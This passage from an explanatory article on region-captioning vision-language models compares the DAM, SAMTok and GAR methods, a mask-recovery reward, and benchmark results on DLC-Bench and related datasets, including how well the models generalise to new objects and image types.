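If the region is a patch of lawn beside a man with a frisbee, the model would probably mark the man when given "a man throwing a frisbee", so the agreement would be close to 0 even though the caption is true of the image. It might mark most of the patch when given "short green grass in the lower left corner", for an agreement of 0.8. The method also works with boxes, time intervals in a video, and boxes that move over time.

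The earlier version, in *Actor as Its Own Critic* (2026), raised the SAMTok model's score on DLC-Bench from 61.9% to 67.7%. That is about level with DAM's 67.3%, and it didn't require the 1.5 million descriptions DAM was trained on. SAMTok could already describe regions fairly well, so the reward improved an existing skill.

The reward also favours details that make a region easy to find. In a test of questions about regions, accuracy rose by 4.3 points for colour and 2.8 for material, but fell by 3.2 for position and 1.0 for relations between objects. The team explains that recovering a mask depends more on an object's attributes than on where it is relative to other objects. A wrong description can also earn a high reward. If the model mistakes a green slipper for a frog and later marks the same slipper when locating "a green frog", the new mask matches the original perfectly.

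### New objects and new kinds of image

DAM mistook the slipper for a frog, although it receives an image of the whole bedroom along with the close view. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak use of context, while *Describe Anything* lists the mistake among the model's failures and says broader data should reduce such errors.

Wang and colleagues changed both the design and the data. Their model, GAR, encodes the full image with its mask, then gives the language model the features at the region's position alongside those of the full image. The region's features are taken from the encoded full image, so they already contain information from the surroundings. They found that a captioner trained on DAM's data was weak at recognising fine-grained categories, so they had it describe objects from ImageNet-21K, which has very detailed category labels, and used a language model to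 check the descriptions against the labels. This added 456,000 examples.

The 1-billion-parameter version of GAR beat DAM by 4.5 points on DLC-Bench. The two models differ in both design and data, so this result doesn't show which explanation of the slipper is right. But the weakness Wang and colleagues found suggests that learning to describe regions doesn't by itself teach a model the names of unfamiliar objects.

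The gains from adding datasets to DAM's training support the same conclusion, but the added datasets increased the number of regions as well as their variety. *Describe Anything* also reports strong results on datasets that DAM didn't train on, such as 74.7 CIDEr on phrases from Flickr30k, compared with 67.4 for VP-SPHINX. These datasets show everyday scenes, and the scores don't separate objects that appeared in the region data from objects that didn't. A region version of nocaps would separate them by leaving some classes out of the region training and comparing captions of those classes before and after that training.

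There is even less evidence about other kinds of image. DAM's image benchmarks consist of photographs, with no separate test on cartoons, paintings or medical scans. VoCap's caption tests use real-world video and Visual Genome. *MIRCaps* (2026) offers captions of images and regions from mixed domains, which could support broader training, but its region captions are less reliable than its image captions. When people rated the captions for hallucination, with higher scores being better, the image captions averaged 0.97 and the region captions 0.74. The region figure ranged from 0.55 to 0.94 across three sets of ratings, so people may find it hard to agree on which details in a region caption are invented.

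Training on detailed captions of photographs may help a model with other kinds of images. *DenseWorld-1M* added a pretraining stage to a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, using its captions of whole scenes, which link phrases to masks. Accuracy on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, rose from 67.8% to 72.1%. But the captions may not account for the whole gain, because the added stage also trained the image encoder and the language model, which the usual pretraining leaves unchanged. Answering a question about a diagram is also a different task from describing one part of it, so the result doesn't show whether the model would correctly describe an arrow in the diagram or the plant next to it.
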